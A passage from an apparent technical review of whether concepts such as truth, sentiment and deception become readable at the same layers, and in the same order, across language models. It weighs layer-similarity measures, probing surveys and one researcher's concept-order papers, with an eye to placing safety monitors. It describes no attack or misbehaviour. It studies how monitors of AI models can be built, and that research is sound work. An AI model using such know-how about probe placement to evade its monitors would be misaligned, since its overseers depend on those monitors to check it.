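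Part of the conflict may come from the choice of models. The Pythia and Qwen results compare sizes within one family, while Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B come from different developers. The one-to-one match is also based on a visual reading of the tables, without a separate test. The evidence for proportional matching is therefore stronger within a family than between families, and weakest for the early layers of models that differ greatly in depth.

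### Other texts and instruction tuning

Wolfram and Schein repeated the comparison with other kinds of text. Film reviews produced much the same diagonal. When one model received passages from English books and the other received German translations, the scores fell and only a weak diagonal remained. The middle layers were more similar to one another than to early or late layers.

With random strings of 100 letters, digits and punctuation marks, the diagonal disappeared, although many layers still shared neighbours. Early and late layers tended to group strings by their last few characters, such as those ending in "Uc". An early layer of one model could therefore match a late layer of another as well as it matched an early one. The middle layers did not group strings this way and had little in common across models. High similarity between two layers can thus come from a trivial feature such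 as the ending of the text, especially when the activations come from the last token.

Wolfram and Schein compared the base version of Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version, which had further training to make it better at following requests. The two versions matched closely at every depth on web text, but their later layers were much less similar on prompts from a test of instruction following. They suggest that the later layers handle the behavior that instruction tuning changes, or that the developer trained only those layers.

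This matters for monitoring because a monitor usually runs on conversations with a tuned model rather than on news articles. In a comparison based on web text, a probe's layer could appear unchanged by tuning even though its activations on those conversations are quite different.

### Matching single features

Other researchers match individual features instead of whole layers. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, with a 24-layer Mamba model. Mamba models pass information between tokens through a running state instead of attention. Both models were trained on the same text, split into the same tokens.

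They obtained the features by training a sparse autoencoder for each layer. This small extra network rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 24,576. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as a digit or a word ending. They ran a million tokens of web text through both models and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. For each Pythia feature, they then searched all 24 Mamba layers for the feature whose responses correlated most closely with its own.

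The best correlation between Pythia and Mamba features averaged 0.74. It was 0.76 between two Pythia models with different training seeds, and still only 0.81 for a single Pythia model with two sets of autoencoders, so most of the shortfall from 1 comes from the autoencoders rather than from differences between the models. A feature in layer l of Pythia most often had its match around layer 2l of Mamba, so a feature halfway through Pythia, at layer 6, would typically match one near Mamba's layer 12.

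This is the same relative depth, but the other rules can explain it too. Apart from the table that Pythia uses to turn its final activations into predictions, the models have about the same number of parameters. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each is roughly half the size of a Pythia layer. If a feature forms after a fixed amount of computation, it would take twice as many layers to form in Mamba. If it forms a fixed amount of computation before the output, it would also be twice as many layers from the end. All three rules then predict layer 2l. A better test would compare two models that have similar layers but different numbers of layers.

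The closest matches were also mostly between simple features. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match with a correlation above 0.95, and the pairs near 1 typically responded to single tokens, such as particular prefixes, punctuation marks or digits. More complex features, which respond to a theme across varied contexts, mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues think two such features may respond to the same theme but differ in which examples they respond to most strongly. They also note that sparse autoencoders find only some of a model's features. Their result is good evidence that simple features occur in a similar order in two small models, but most concepts a safety monitor looks for are complex.

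### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

People often explain such similarities with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' proposal that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in training data, objective, or whether they process text or images. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, texts and images are shadows of the same world, and networks that learn enough from either will arrive at similar representations of it.

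"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect different models to develop similar representations. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, larger models are more likely to find the best of these, and training tends to favour simple solutions. As evidence, the paper compares vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the images that the vision models represented as similar. The highest similarity score between models was only 0.16 out of 1, and the paper leaves open whether that is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with much left to explain.

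Even if the hypothesis is right, we can learn little about depth from this evidence. The score for two models is the highest score of any pair of layers, one from each model, regardless of their depths. A perfect match between layer 5 of one model and layer 30 of another would support the hypothesis as much as one at equal depths.

The 2026 criticism mostly concerns the similarity measures. Gröger and colleagues show that the width and depth of large models can both raise the scores without any real similarity. With a fixed number of examples, the CKA between two unrelated sets of activations rises as their number of dimensions increases. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and the highest of many chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 pairs, while two 80-layer models have 6,400.

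Their remedy is to shuffle the examples of one model, so that its activations for one text face the other model's activations for a different text, and then to repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they take a high percentile of the resulting scores, τ, as the new zero:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

Correcting for chance reduces a raw score of 0.5 to 0.17 if chance alone often gives 0.4. With this correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between capability and mutual nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, based on these results, is that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall geometry.

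This criticism does not undermine Wolfram and Schein's diagonal. Every cell in a given table uses the same two models and the same texts, so differences in width between models cannot produce a pattern within the table. The chance level of their measure also does not depend on width.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) object in *Back into Plato's Cave* that ten neighbours out of about a thousand items capture only coarse structure. A picture of a car may have another car as its neighbour only because such a small collection contains nothing closer. When they searched 15 million items, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of text models and pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. This suggests that comparisons between language models hold up better, although the text pair they name, OpenLlama-3B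 and OpenLlama-13B, comes from a single family. Wolfram and Schein also used ten neighbours among only about two thousand texts, so their diagonal may mostly reflect coarse differences such as topic and format.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion that only local structure converges. They argue that the earlier comparison confused whether a measure is local or global with whether it counts relations or distances. They measured global relations by finding the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each model, then counting the links two models share. After the same correction for chance, vision and language models still shared more links as capability grew. The trend flattened when they also required the lengths of the shared links, or the distances between shared neighbours, to match closely.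 If language models differ from one another in the same way, a monitor's alarm threshold would be harder to reuse across models than its layer, because the threshold depends on distances in the activations.

### One concept among thousands of directions

Layer similarity is hard to use for monitoring because a single concept may contribute very little to it. Suppose a layer's activations have a total variance of 100, spread over many directions. Along one additional direction, true statements are at +0.5 and false ones at −0.5, with almost no other variation. A probe on that direction separates the two classes perfectly. The squared distance between the activations of two random texts is about 200, and truth contributes at most 1. Deleting the direction would reduce the probe's AUROC from 1 to 0.5 but change a typical squared distance by half a percent or less. Most neighbour lists and the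 CKA score would stay nearly the same.

Real similarity scores can be similarly lopsided. In Koepke and colleagues' comparison of image and text models, three directions accounted for 80% of the CKA score. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) found that similarity between language models is also mostly coarse. They compared the next-to-last layers of 16 models by correlating the distances between sentences. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but near 0.10 when each sentence was paired only with the nearest 0.5% of the set. Some of that drop is expected, because a correlation usually falls when the distances cover a narrower range.

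They also tested which differences in meaning affect the similarity by giving one model the original sentences and the other altered versions that kept many of the same words. Changing the logical scope, roughly the difference between "all did not" and "not all did", lowered the similarity much more than changing who did what to whom. Similarity between two models may therefore be weak evidence of how each represents the roles of the people in a sentence, which could matter a great deal for a deception monitor.

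*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical version of this problem. It argues that measures based on correlation cannot determine what a representation is about when several properties occur together. For example, two layers share the neighbours of the ice-climbing article, but this overlap alone does not establish whether the layers represent the invitation to follow someone on Twitter, the style of a news site, or something else these pages have in common.

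A concept can be readable in two layers that aren't similar. Llama's layers 10 and 30 had no neighbours in common for the climbing article, but a concept can stay readable in the residual stream over that many layers. Models whose layers match well can also differ on a particular concept. Layers at the same depth match in the 32-layer Llama and Mistral models, but Aiersilan's truthfulness tests peaked in a different order in the two. A table of similar layers, or a map between layers learned from general text, can suggest where to start looking for a concept in a new model, but finding the best layer still requires labelled examples.

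## Probing surveys of many concepts in several model families

Researchers can use labelled examples to compare the depths at which many concepts become readable in several models. These surveys give moderate support to the idea that concepts become readable in the same order across models, but little support to the idea that each concept does so at the same relative depth. They also show that the measured depth depends heavily on choices such as how the examples are worded and how the activations are scaled.

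### Grammar before meaning in BERT

Tenney and colleagues probed BERT for eight properties, several of which older language software computed in sequence. In BERT, parts of speech came first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies and semantic roles (who did what to whom), and links between mentions of the same thing came last. The agreement between the 12-layer and 24-layer models supports the strongest form of the claim, though only within one family.

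Besides the layer weights already described, they used a second measure of depth. They trained a series of probes, the first with access only to the embedding and each later one with access to one more layer. If Δ_l is the improvement in score from adding layer l, the expected layer is

$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta_l}$$

For example, suppose the score is 0.60 with the embedding alone and rises to 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90 as layers 1, 2 and 3 are added to the probe. The improvements are 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, so the expected layer is 1.4. The sum starts at layer 1 to exclude what the probe can predict from the embedding alone, which is often a lot. For part-of-speech tags, the probe was already 89% correct with only the embedding.

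The two measures gave the same general order but very different depths. In the 24-layer BERT, many tasks improved most in layers 1 to 7, or 0.04 to 0.29 of the depth, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20, or 0.38 to 0.83. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since simple word statistics are enough to classify many examples, while hard examples need many more layers. The order also holds only on average. Given "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", BERT first classified Toronto as a city. It switched to a sports team only after identifying Toronto as the thing being smoked, so a step that usually comes later informed an earlier one.

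Even for BERT, the order depends on the tests. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of this research, points out that Nelson Liu and colleagues (2019), who used different probing tasks, found parts of speech easiest to read in the middle layers of both versions.

### Concept depth in nine models

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to two Gemma, two LLaMA and five Qwen models, with 18 to 40 layers. They used nine sets of yes-or-no examples: three about facts, four about emotion or tone, and two about reasoning. They fitted a logistic regression probe at each layer.

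Jin and colleagues measured depth in two ways. The jumping point is the first relative depth at which accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the previous layer. The converging point is meant to be where accuracy levels off. The printed formula defines it as the last layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3%, but if accuracy plateaus, that layer would nearly always be close to the end of the network. Since they report many early converging points, they presumably used the start of the plateau.

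On the same examples, different models' accuracy curves across layers mostly have similar shapes. Accuracy on Cities, a set of statements such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", climbs steeply and then stays near perfect. On Coinflip, where the model has to track a coin through several possible flips, accuracy tends to peak in the middle layers and then fall. Counterfact, a harder set of factual statements, requires deeper layers than Cities.

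The second question was whether models of different sizes in one family agree. Larger models generally reached a higher peak accuracy and converged at a smaller fraction of their depth, with exceptions such as Coinflip, on which larger Qwen models converged later. The third question was how families compare at about 7 billion parameters. Their peak accuracies were often nearly the same, but their converging points could be far apart, as on Counterfact and HateEval, a set of tweets labelled for hate speech. Jin and colleagues call this a "comparable understanding", which describes the accuracies better than the depths.

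Their detailed results include accuracy at the first layer, a quarter of the way through and halfway through, given here in that order.

| Examples | Gemma-7B | LLaMA-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.59, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.49, 0.93, 1.00 | 0.44, 0.81, 0.99 |
| Sarcasm (headlines) | 0.72, 0.89, 0.91 | 0.71, 0.89, 0.92 | 0.77, 0.85, 0.88 |
| Counterfact | 0.50, 0.70, 0.84 | 0.49, 0.68, 0.80 | 0.48, 0.56, 0.73 |
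| Coinflip | 0.69, 0.61, 0.77 | 0.55, 0.62, 0.92 | 0.55, 0.62, 0.66 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the onset for Cities falls in the first quarter of the layers in Gemma and LLaMA but in the second quarter in Qwen. This counts against the claim that concepts form at the same fraction of depth in different models, as do the earlier converging points in larger models. The results do support a broad band of depths and a rough order, since Cities comes before Counterfact in all three models. They don't support a finer order. Coinflip has only 500 examples, and its curves differ so much between models that its place in the order is unclear.

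The depth can also vary for a single concept. In Gemma-2B, accuracy levelled off at later layers when Jin and colleagues put a meaningless string such as "aaa" in front of each text. Storing the model's weights with only 8 bits each had a similar effect.

### Easy concepts can look early

Jin and colleagues conclude that harder concepts need deeper layers, but their definition of difficulty is partly circular, because they call a set of examples easy if probes reach high accuracy on it at shallow or middle layers. As a separate check, they asked three chat models to answer the examples directly. CommonClaim, a set of common-knowledge statements, and Sarcasm were the second and third hardest of the nine sets for the chat models, with average accuracies of 65% and 66%, although both were easy by the probe measure.

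A hard concept can also appear to form later than an easy one when both form over the same layers. Suppose the activations of each class follow a bell curve, and the class averages are d standard deviations apart. The best possible accuracy is then Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so an accuracy of 0.9 requires a gap of about 2.56. Suppose also that the gap at relative depth s is 8s for the easy concept and 4s for the hard one. The easy concept reaches 0.9 at a depth of 0.32 and the hard one at 0.64, although both grow steadily from input to output. Using the depth at which each gap reaches half its final size would give 0.5 for both.

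This can also happen between models. If a larger model separates the hard concept somewhat better, with a gap of 5s, the concept's onset moves from 0.64 to 0.51. The earlier convergence that Jin and colleagues found in larger models may therefore partly reflect a stronger signal at every depth. And if several models find the same concepts difficult, the onset depths will tend to fall in the same order even if the models don't process the concepts in the same sequence. A measure that doesn't depend on a fixed accuracy threshold gives more convincing evidence of a shared order.

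### Words that give the answer away

In all three 7-billion-parameter models, a probe can detect sarcastic headlines with an accuracy above 0.7 after a single layer. It does about as well on the film reviews in IMDb, another of the nine datasets. One layer is unlikely to represent irony, but it can combine information about which words appear, and a review that contains "worst" is probably negative. In Cities, individual words such as "Zagreb" and "Japan" don't indicate whether a statement is true, and accuracy at the first layer is close to chance. So sentiment seems to form earlier than truth in this survey partly because of how the examples were built.

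Unequal classes can similarly make a concept seem fully formed from the start. In LLaMA-13B, probe accuracy on CommonClaim is 0.74 at the first layer and 0.76 halfway through, but the AUROC rises from 0.62 to 0.75 over the same layers, so the concept becomes more readable with depth. Accuracy is already high at the first layer because the probe puts nearly every example in the larger class. Its F1 score there, which depends on finding examples of the positive class, is only 0.03.

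Surface words matter for these comparisons because probes can read them more easily at some layers than at others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models from several families for a word's dictionary form and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, linear probes identified the dictionary form with 0.8 to 1.0 accuracy in the first layers, and then got steadily worse. Accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-Large, but much less in Pythia-6.9B. Two models could therefore have different profiles for sentiment simply because one retains individual words through more layers. Accuracy for inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at all layers, so the depth at which it peaks would mean very little.

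*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a somewhat different curve for the identity of the input token. Linear decoding of the token is least accurate in the middle half of the network, partly recovers later, and declines again near the end. A probe that relies on particular words rather than the concept could therefore peak both early and late.

### Control tasks

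The best-known remedy measures how much a probe could achieve by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random part-of-speech tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as a verb and "run" always as an adjective. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising the tag for each word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

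This correction changed which layer looked best in ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word vectors.

| ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer but clearly more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer get some of their accuracy from word identity, which is easier to read there. The result was less clear for grammatical dependencies, where the simpler of two probes had nearly the same selectivity on both layers.

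Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task can be trivial, because a lookup table with no trained parameters would solve it for every word in the training set. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags drops substantially when the probe uses activations from an untrained model instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends on both the activations and the probe's capacity to memorise.

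Subtracting the control score lowers the selectivity of any layer where words are easy to identify. If words are hardest to identify in the middle layers of most models, this will shift the best layer towards the middle in those models. Some of the agreement between models on depth would then come from the correction.

Control tasks also need words that recur, but most concepts a monitor checks for are properties of whole texts. For these concepts, it works better to use different words in the training and test examples, compare each layer's probe with a probe on the embedding, or write examples like those in Cities, where no single word determines the answer.

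### How much of the order is shared

The broadest recent survey, *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026), probed ten models for 58 features of single words that psychologists have measured, such as how common a word is, how concrete it is and how pleasant people find it. Five models are encoders, which read text in both directions, as BERT does, and five are decoders, which predict the next token, as chat models do. The encoders have 24 layers each, and the decoders have 24 to 64.

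At each layer they fitted a linear regression from activations to the human values for 4,000 words at a time. They scored it by R², the share of the variation it predicts on new words, minus the R² from shuffled values. They located each feature at a centre of mass across layers, weighting each layer by how far its score exceeded the worst layer's. This avoids the pull towards the middle that comes from weighting layers by raw accuracy.

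Word frequency tended to appear in earlier layers than concreteness and emotional tone. When Tikhomirova and Wulff averaged each word's activations over 50 sentences, the rank correlation between two models' feature depths exceeded 0.30 for every pair of models, and 0.70 for some pairs of encoders and some pairs of decoders. If the depths are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.30 means that two features come in the same order in both models about 60% of the time, and 0.70 means about 75%, compared with 50% by chance. The 58 features overlap considerably (ten measure frequency), but the correlations persisted without the features for frequency and the variety of contexts in which a word appears.

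This is the best evidence among these surveys for the claim about order, though it is much stronger for models of similar design than for models of different designs. It doesn't support the claim that concepts form at the same fraction of a model's depth, because Tikhomirova and Wulff found that models differ in how the features are spread over their layers.

Other results give less support to a shared order. Diera and Scherp took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a dictionary of how words are related, and kept the words in the test pairs out of training. Antonyms such as "happy" and "sad" were the easiest to detect in all three of their models, and synonyms had the lowest peak accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy peaked at 0.98 for antonyms and 0.74 for synonyms. The relations did not peak in a consistent order of depth, even though their ranking by difficulty was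 stable. Accuracy also varied little across layers, so the study supports at most the claim about a broad band.

Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, also reports only a broad pattern. The study covers four instruction-tuned models and 16 categories of task, with one linear probe per layer. The probes could read spatial navigation and logical reasoning at earlier layers than some other categories. But the study used only 215 prompts, or about 13 per category, so a single prompt changes a category's accuracy by nearly eight percentage points. With 16 categories, the true rank correlation between two models had to be about 0.65 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study would usually miss a correlation as weak as the lowest in Tikhomirova and Wulff's survey. Bouwens therefore groups layers into early, middle and late, which tests the band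 claim, whereas Henry tests the order of concepts directly in a much larger set of models.

### The same model, prepared differently

Before fitting the probes, Bouwens rescaled the activations to a common mean and spread. Without that step, the order of the categories had a correlation of only 0.29 with the original order. Scaling each prompt's activations to the same length instead gave a correlation of 0.10. The models and prompts were unchanged, so two researchers who prepare the data differently could report almost unrelated orders for the same model.

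Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the way a word is presented also affects the profile. Profiles for isolated words varied more with depth and peaked later. Profiles for words in sentences were flatter, staying at 80% to 90% of the peak score over large parts of the network. They judge these differences to be about as large as the differences between models.

Their correction for chance also changes which layer scores best. In the encoders, 30% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network by raw R², but only 7% were by the corrected score. Each word appears only once in their data, so memorising words can't help on the test words as it does in Hewitt and Liang's control task. Instead, the regressions on shuffled values did worse than always guessing the average, with an R² as low as −0.58. Subtracting a negative R² raises the corrected score, so this method may favour layers where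 the regression overfits most.

A flat profile may also depend on testing probes with the wording used in training. Diera and Scherp trained their probes on sentences such as "A and B are connected" and then tested Llama on "A occurs with B". Accuracy averaged over layers and relations fell from 0.72 to 0.47. The best layers still scored highly, but those scores are hard to interpret because a probe that applies one label too freely will score well on examples of that relation. Picking a layer from a plateau is therefore risky, since layers that are equally good on one phrasing may not be on another.

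One small study, *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues, 2026), contradicts even the claim about a broad band. It compared idioms such as "bite the bullet" with ordinary sentences such as "the dog is outside". In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy peaked at 0.975 in layers 12 to 16, or 0.75 to 1.00 of the depth. In Gemma-3-1B, it peaked at 0.85 in the embedding and fell to near chance by the end.

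There were only 40 sentences, so those peaks correspond to 39 and 34 correct answers. The embedding has no information about context, so Gemma's peak must come from the words themselves. Gemma's later decline may also be misleading, because the probe used 15 of the 1,152 numbers in each activation, chosen for how much they varied rather than how well they distinguished idioms from ordinary sentences. On those 15 numbers, the distance between the average idiom and the average ordinary sentence kept growing until layer 25, near the end of the network.

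## A direct test of concept order across 28 to 35 models

Few researchers have set out to test whether concepts form in the same order in every model. In April 2026, before running his main analysis, an independent researcher named Henry predicted on his website that a concept's depth would vary between model families but the order of concepts would stay consistent. His first results supported the prediction, but in his later results the answer depends on how one picks a single depth for a concept whose profile has several peaks.

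Three papers report this work. The first covers seven concepts in 35 models (29 base and six instruction-tuned) from eight families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) extends the analysis to 17 concepts in the 29 base models and tracks how each concept's direction changes with depth. The third, *Concept Encoding Strategies Across 28 Transformers*, is the largest test of concept order, but its figures here are taken from the other two papers' accounts of it. Version 2 of the first two papers, from August 2026, withdraws several claims made in May.

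### Separation and its peaks

The seven concepts are credibility, certainty, causation, order in time, sentiment, negation and moral valence. For each one, Henry used 250 pairs of texts, saved the activation at the last token after every layer, and measured how far apart the two classes were:

$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \mu^+_l - \mu^-_l \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^+_l + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma^-_l\right)}}$$

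The numerator is the distance between the two class averages at layer l. In the denominator, tr Σ is the variance within a class, summed over all the numbers in the activation. If the averages are 3 apart and each class has a total variance of 4, then S = 3/√4 = 1.5.

S needs no training, but it can miss what a trained probe would find. If the variance of each class increases by 12 along a direction unrelated to the concept, S falls to 3/4 = 0.75, although a probe that ignores this direction is as accurate as before. In real models, a few directions account for much of the variance, so S can peak at a different layer from probe accuracy.

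S is also based only on the difference between the class averages. Henry compared a difference-of-means probe with logistic regression at the same layer for 102 concept-model pairs. The average AUROC was 0.965 for difference of means and 0.998 for logistic regression. Most pairs showed almost no gap, but in the 22 where difference of means scored below 0.95, logistic regression scored 0.119 higher on average. These pairs mainly involved deception, threat severity, causation and authorization, so the two methods are less interchangeable than Marks and Tegmark's results for truth suggested.

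To find where a concept forms, Henry looks for local peaks in the curve of S against depth. A peak's prominence is its height above the higher of the two low points on either side. A peak counts if its prominence is at least 0.5% of the curve's maximum and it is at least two layers from the next peak. Henry merges two peaks if the valley between them is shallower than 3% of the highest peak. The low points between the remaining peaks divide the network into regions, which Henry calls concept allocation zones. These regions cover every layer, so the fact that a layer is in one is not evidence that the concept forms there.

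The resulting average is 2.2 regions per concept and model, down from 3.4 in version 1, which used an older data set. Of the 493 combinations of 17 concepts and 29 models, 380 have more than one region. The number of regions depends on the threshold. In GPT-2-XL, the seven concepts have ten regions in total at a threshold of 0.5%, but only one each at 10%.

Some of the extra peaks are far apart. In OPT-2.7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, causation peaks at layers 1, 4 and 23, counting from 0. The early and late peaks of a concept tend to lie along different directions. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and near 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine between early and late peaks averaged 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept.

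Henry predicted that early peaks would reflect individual words and late peaks the meaning of the whole text. To test this, he compared the directions with the embeddings of related words, such as "reliable" and "dubious" for credibility. The cosines were about 0.02 at both early and late peaks, so the test did not support his prediction. It is still unclear whether the peaks are two separate signals or one whose direction changes gradually with depth.

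### Choosing one peak

To put concepts in order, a researcher has to choose one depth for each. The usual choice is the layer with the tallest peak. Henry's preferred choice is the peak of the region with the highest composite score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{prominence}}{\bar S}\left(1 + \frac{C_{\text{peak}}}{\bar C}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\text{width}}{L}}$$

S̄ is the average separation over all layers, and the width is the number of layers in the region. C is the share of the activations' variance along the direction in which they vary most, and C̄ is its average over layers. The score is therefore higher for peaks that stand out from their surroundings and have wide regions.

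The two rules can give very different results. In a hypothetical 32-layer model, separation rises from 0.10 to 0.70 at layer 8, dips to 0.60 at layer 20, climbs to 0.80 at layer 24 and ends at 0.70. The average separation is about 0.6, and C equals its average at both peaks.

| | Early peak | Late peak |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8 | 24 |
| Relative depth | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Separation | 0.70 | 0.80 |
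| Prominence | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Width of region | 20 layers | 12 layers |
| Composite score | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The concept is three quarters of the way through the model if located by the tallest peak, and one quarter of the way through if located by the composite score. Both numbers come from the same curve, so neither is a measurement error.

### Comparing two orders

Kendall's tau measures how well two orders agree. For every pair of concepts, one checks whether both orders put the same concept first. With n concepts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

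$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{reversed pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical orders have a tau of 1, reversed orders have −1, and unrelated orders average 0. Suppose the average order across many models is negation, sentiment, causation, credibility. One model has the depths below, with two peaks for credibility.

| Concept | Place in average order | Depth, using credibility's late peak | Depth, using credibility's early peak |
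|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sentiment | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Causation | 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Credibility | 4 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

With the late peak, the model's order matches the average order on five of the six pairs and reverses only sentiment and causation, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, which is good agreement. With the early peak, credibility moves from last place to first. This reverses its three pairs as well and lowers tau to (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33, which is mild disagreement.

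### Four values of tau

In version 1, Henry compared each model's concept order with the average order and reported a median tau of 0.473, with positive values in all 26 base models. For version 2, he recomputed the result from scratch on 29 base models and got a median of 0.05, with 17 positive values and 12 negative, which is compatible with chance (p = 0.54). Version 1 does not describe its method in enough detail to explain the whole difference, but the median rose to 0.43 when he used the tallest peak instead of the highest composite score on the same models and concepts.

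| Analysis | Concepts | Base models | Peak used | Median tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 7 | 26 | Not fully documented | 0.473 |
| Version 2 | 7 | 29 | Highest composite score | 0.05 |
| Version 2 | 7 | 29 | Tallest | 0.43 |
| Validation paper | 17 | 28 | Tallest | 0.404 |

Henry treats 0.05 as the main result for the seven concepts because his final definition includes the composite score, and he counts the prediction as not supported for those concepts. He counts the prediction as partially supported for the 17 concepts and gives that larger analysis priority.

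The low figure looks like chance. For two unrelated orders of seven concepts, tau varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.32. The 29 values ran from −0.71 to 0.62, about as wide a range as unrelated orders would produce. The 17-concept result is harder to attribute to chance. With that many concepts, the standard deviation is only about 0.18, and 27 of the 28 models had a positive tau, with the other at exactly zero. But the 28 results are not independent, because 22 of the 29 base models belong to four families (Pythia, OPT, Qwen and GPT-2).

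A tau of 0.404 means that a model agrees with the average order on about 70% of pairs of concepts, compared with 50% by chance. Two models may agree less with each other. If each model departs from the average order on a random 30% of pairs, two models agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them. If all models agree on some pairs and order the rest at random, two models agree on about 70%. This range of 58% to 70% is similar to the one in Tikhomirova and Wulff's survey of word features.

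There are good reasons to prefer the tallest peak for this question, since most other studies use it and the composite score hasn't been shown to reflect how much a region matters. In the validation paper, when Henry removed the concept's direction, it had almost no effect in some early regions with high scores but reduced separation by about 30% in later regions with lower scores. Still, anyone who chooses the tallest peak now already knows that it gives the more favourable answer. The evidence supports a moderate shared order of best layers, but the order can disappear under another reasonable definition of where a concept forms.

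### "The" depth of a concept

The figure rises from 0.05 to 0.43 with no change to any model. When a concept has several peaks, its depth depends on the rule used to choose among them, and a rule that switches between distant peaks can scramble the order of concepts.

Even under one rule, near-ties make the choice of layer fragile. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, negation has a composite score of 0.44 at layer 13 and 0.41 at layer 19, so a small change in the data could move its depth from 0.27 to 0.40. For the concept of credibility, Henry's main example in version 1 was a peak at layer 29, a depth of 0.60. After he rebuilt the data set with the full 250 pairs per concept, the main peak was at layer 45, a depth of 0.94.

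In the companion paper, Henry locates each concept a third way, by the first layer after the highest-scoring region ends, which gives a different order. Exfiltration (the theft of data) is the deepest of the 17 concepts by tallest peak, but only twelfth from the shallow end by this measure. Certainty moves from the middle of the list to second deepest. Averages also hide differences between models. For moral valence, the mean depth by this measure is 0.73 and the median is 0.92, because the measure places it much earlier in a minority of models.

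The evidence here gives little support to the strongest version of the claim, that a concept forms at the same fraction of the depth in every model. In the validation paper, a method based on surface wording places credibility in the first quarter of the network in 9 of 28 models, but credibility's main peak in GPT-2-XL is near the end. The broad-band version is little better supported for this concept. Averaged over models, the relative depths of the 17 concepts range from 0.21 for specificity to 0.81 for exfiltration, so even the averages don't all fall in the middle half.

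### New sentences for the same concepts

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote all the examples for the seven-concept analysis, so the results could reflect how that one model portrays credibility or certainty. For the larger analysis, Henry used pairs from 14 language models and kept only the pairs on which the contributing models agreed.

In four models of different designs, he measured the depth of each concept with both sets of examples. Broad categories of concepts kept their order, but the peaks for individual concepts moved by a median of 9.4 percentage points of depth, or about three layers in a 32-layer model. Version 1 had stated that individual concepts kept their order in all four models. If two papers test different models with different examples, a gap of this size between their peaks is weak evidence that the models differ.

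Agreement between language models did not guarantee good examples. Thirty-one people rated 180 of the pairs and judged 66% of them clean. Fourteen of the 17 concepts did reasonably well, but causation, deception and especially moral valence did not. None of the ten moral-valence pairs was clean, because the contrasting passages tended to be morally bad instead of neutral. A probe can separate such pairs perfectly by learning to tell good from bad, so high accuracy would not reveal that it had failed to learn whether a text makes a moral judgement.

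Deception is the most important concept for a safety monitor, and the only one on which logistic regression clearly fell short, with an AUROC of 0.976. Henry suspects that labelling errors are the cause. He had already found that about 72% of the exfiltration pairs had reversed labels, and corrected them. The depth he reports for deception is therefore a doubtful guide to where to place a monitor.

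### A withdrawn match between models

If a concept has an early and a late peak in each of two models, the early directions might correspond to each other, and so might the late ones. Testing this requires rotating one model's activations to line up with the other's. If the directions do correspond, the early direction in one model should then be closer to the other model's early direction than to its late one.

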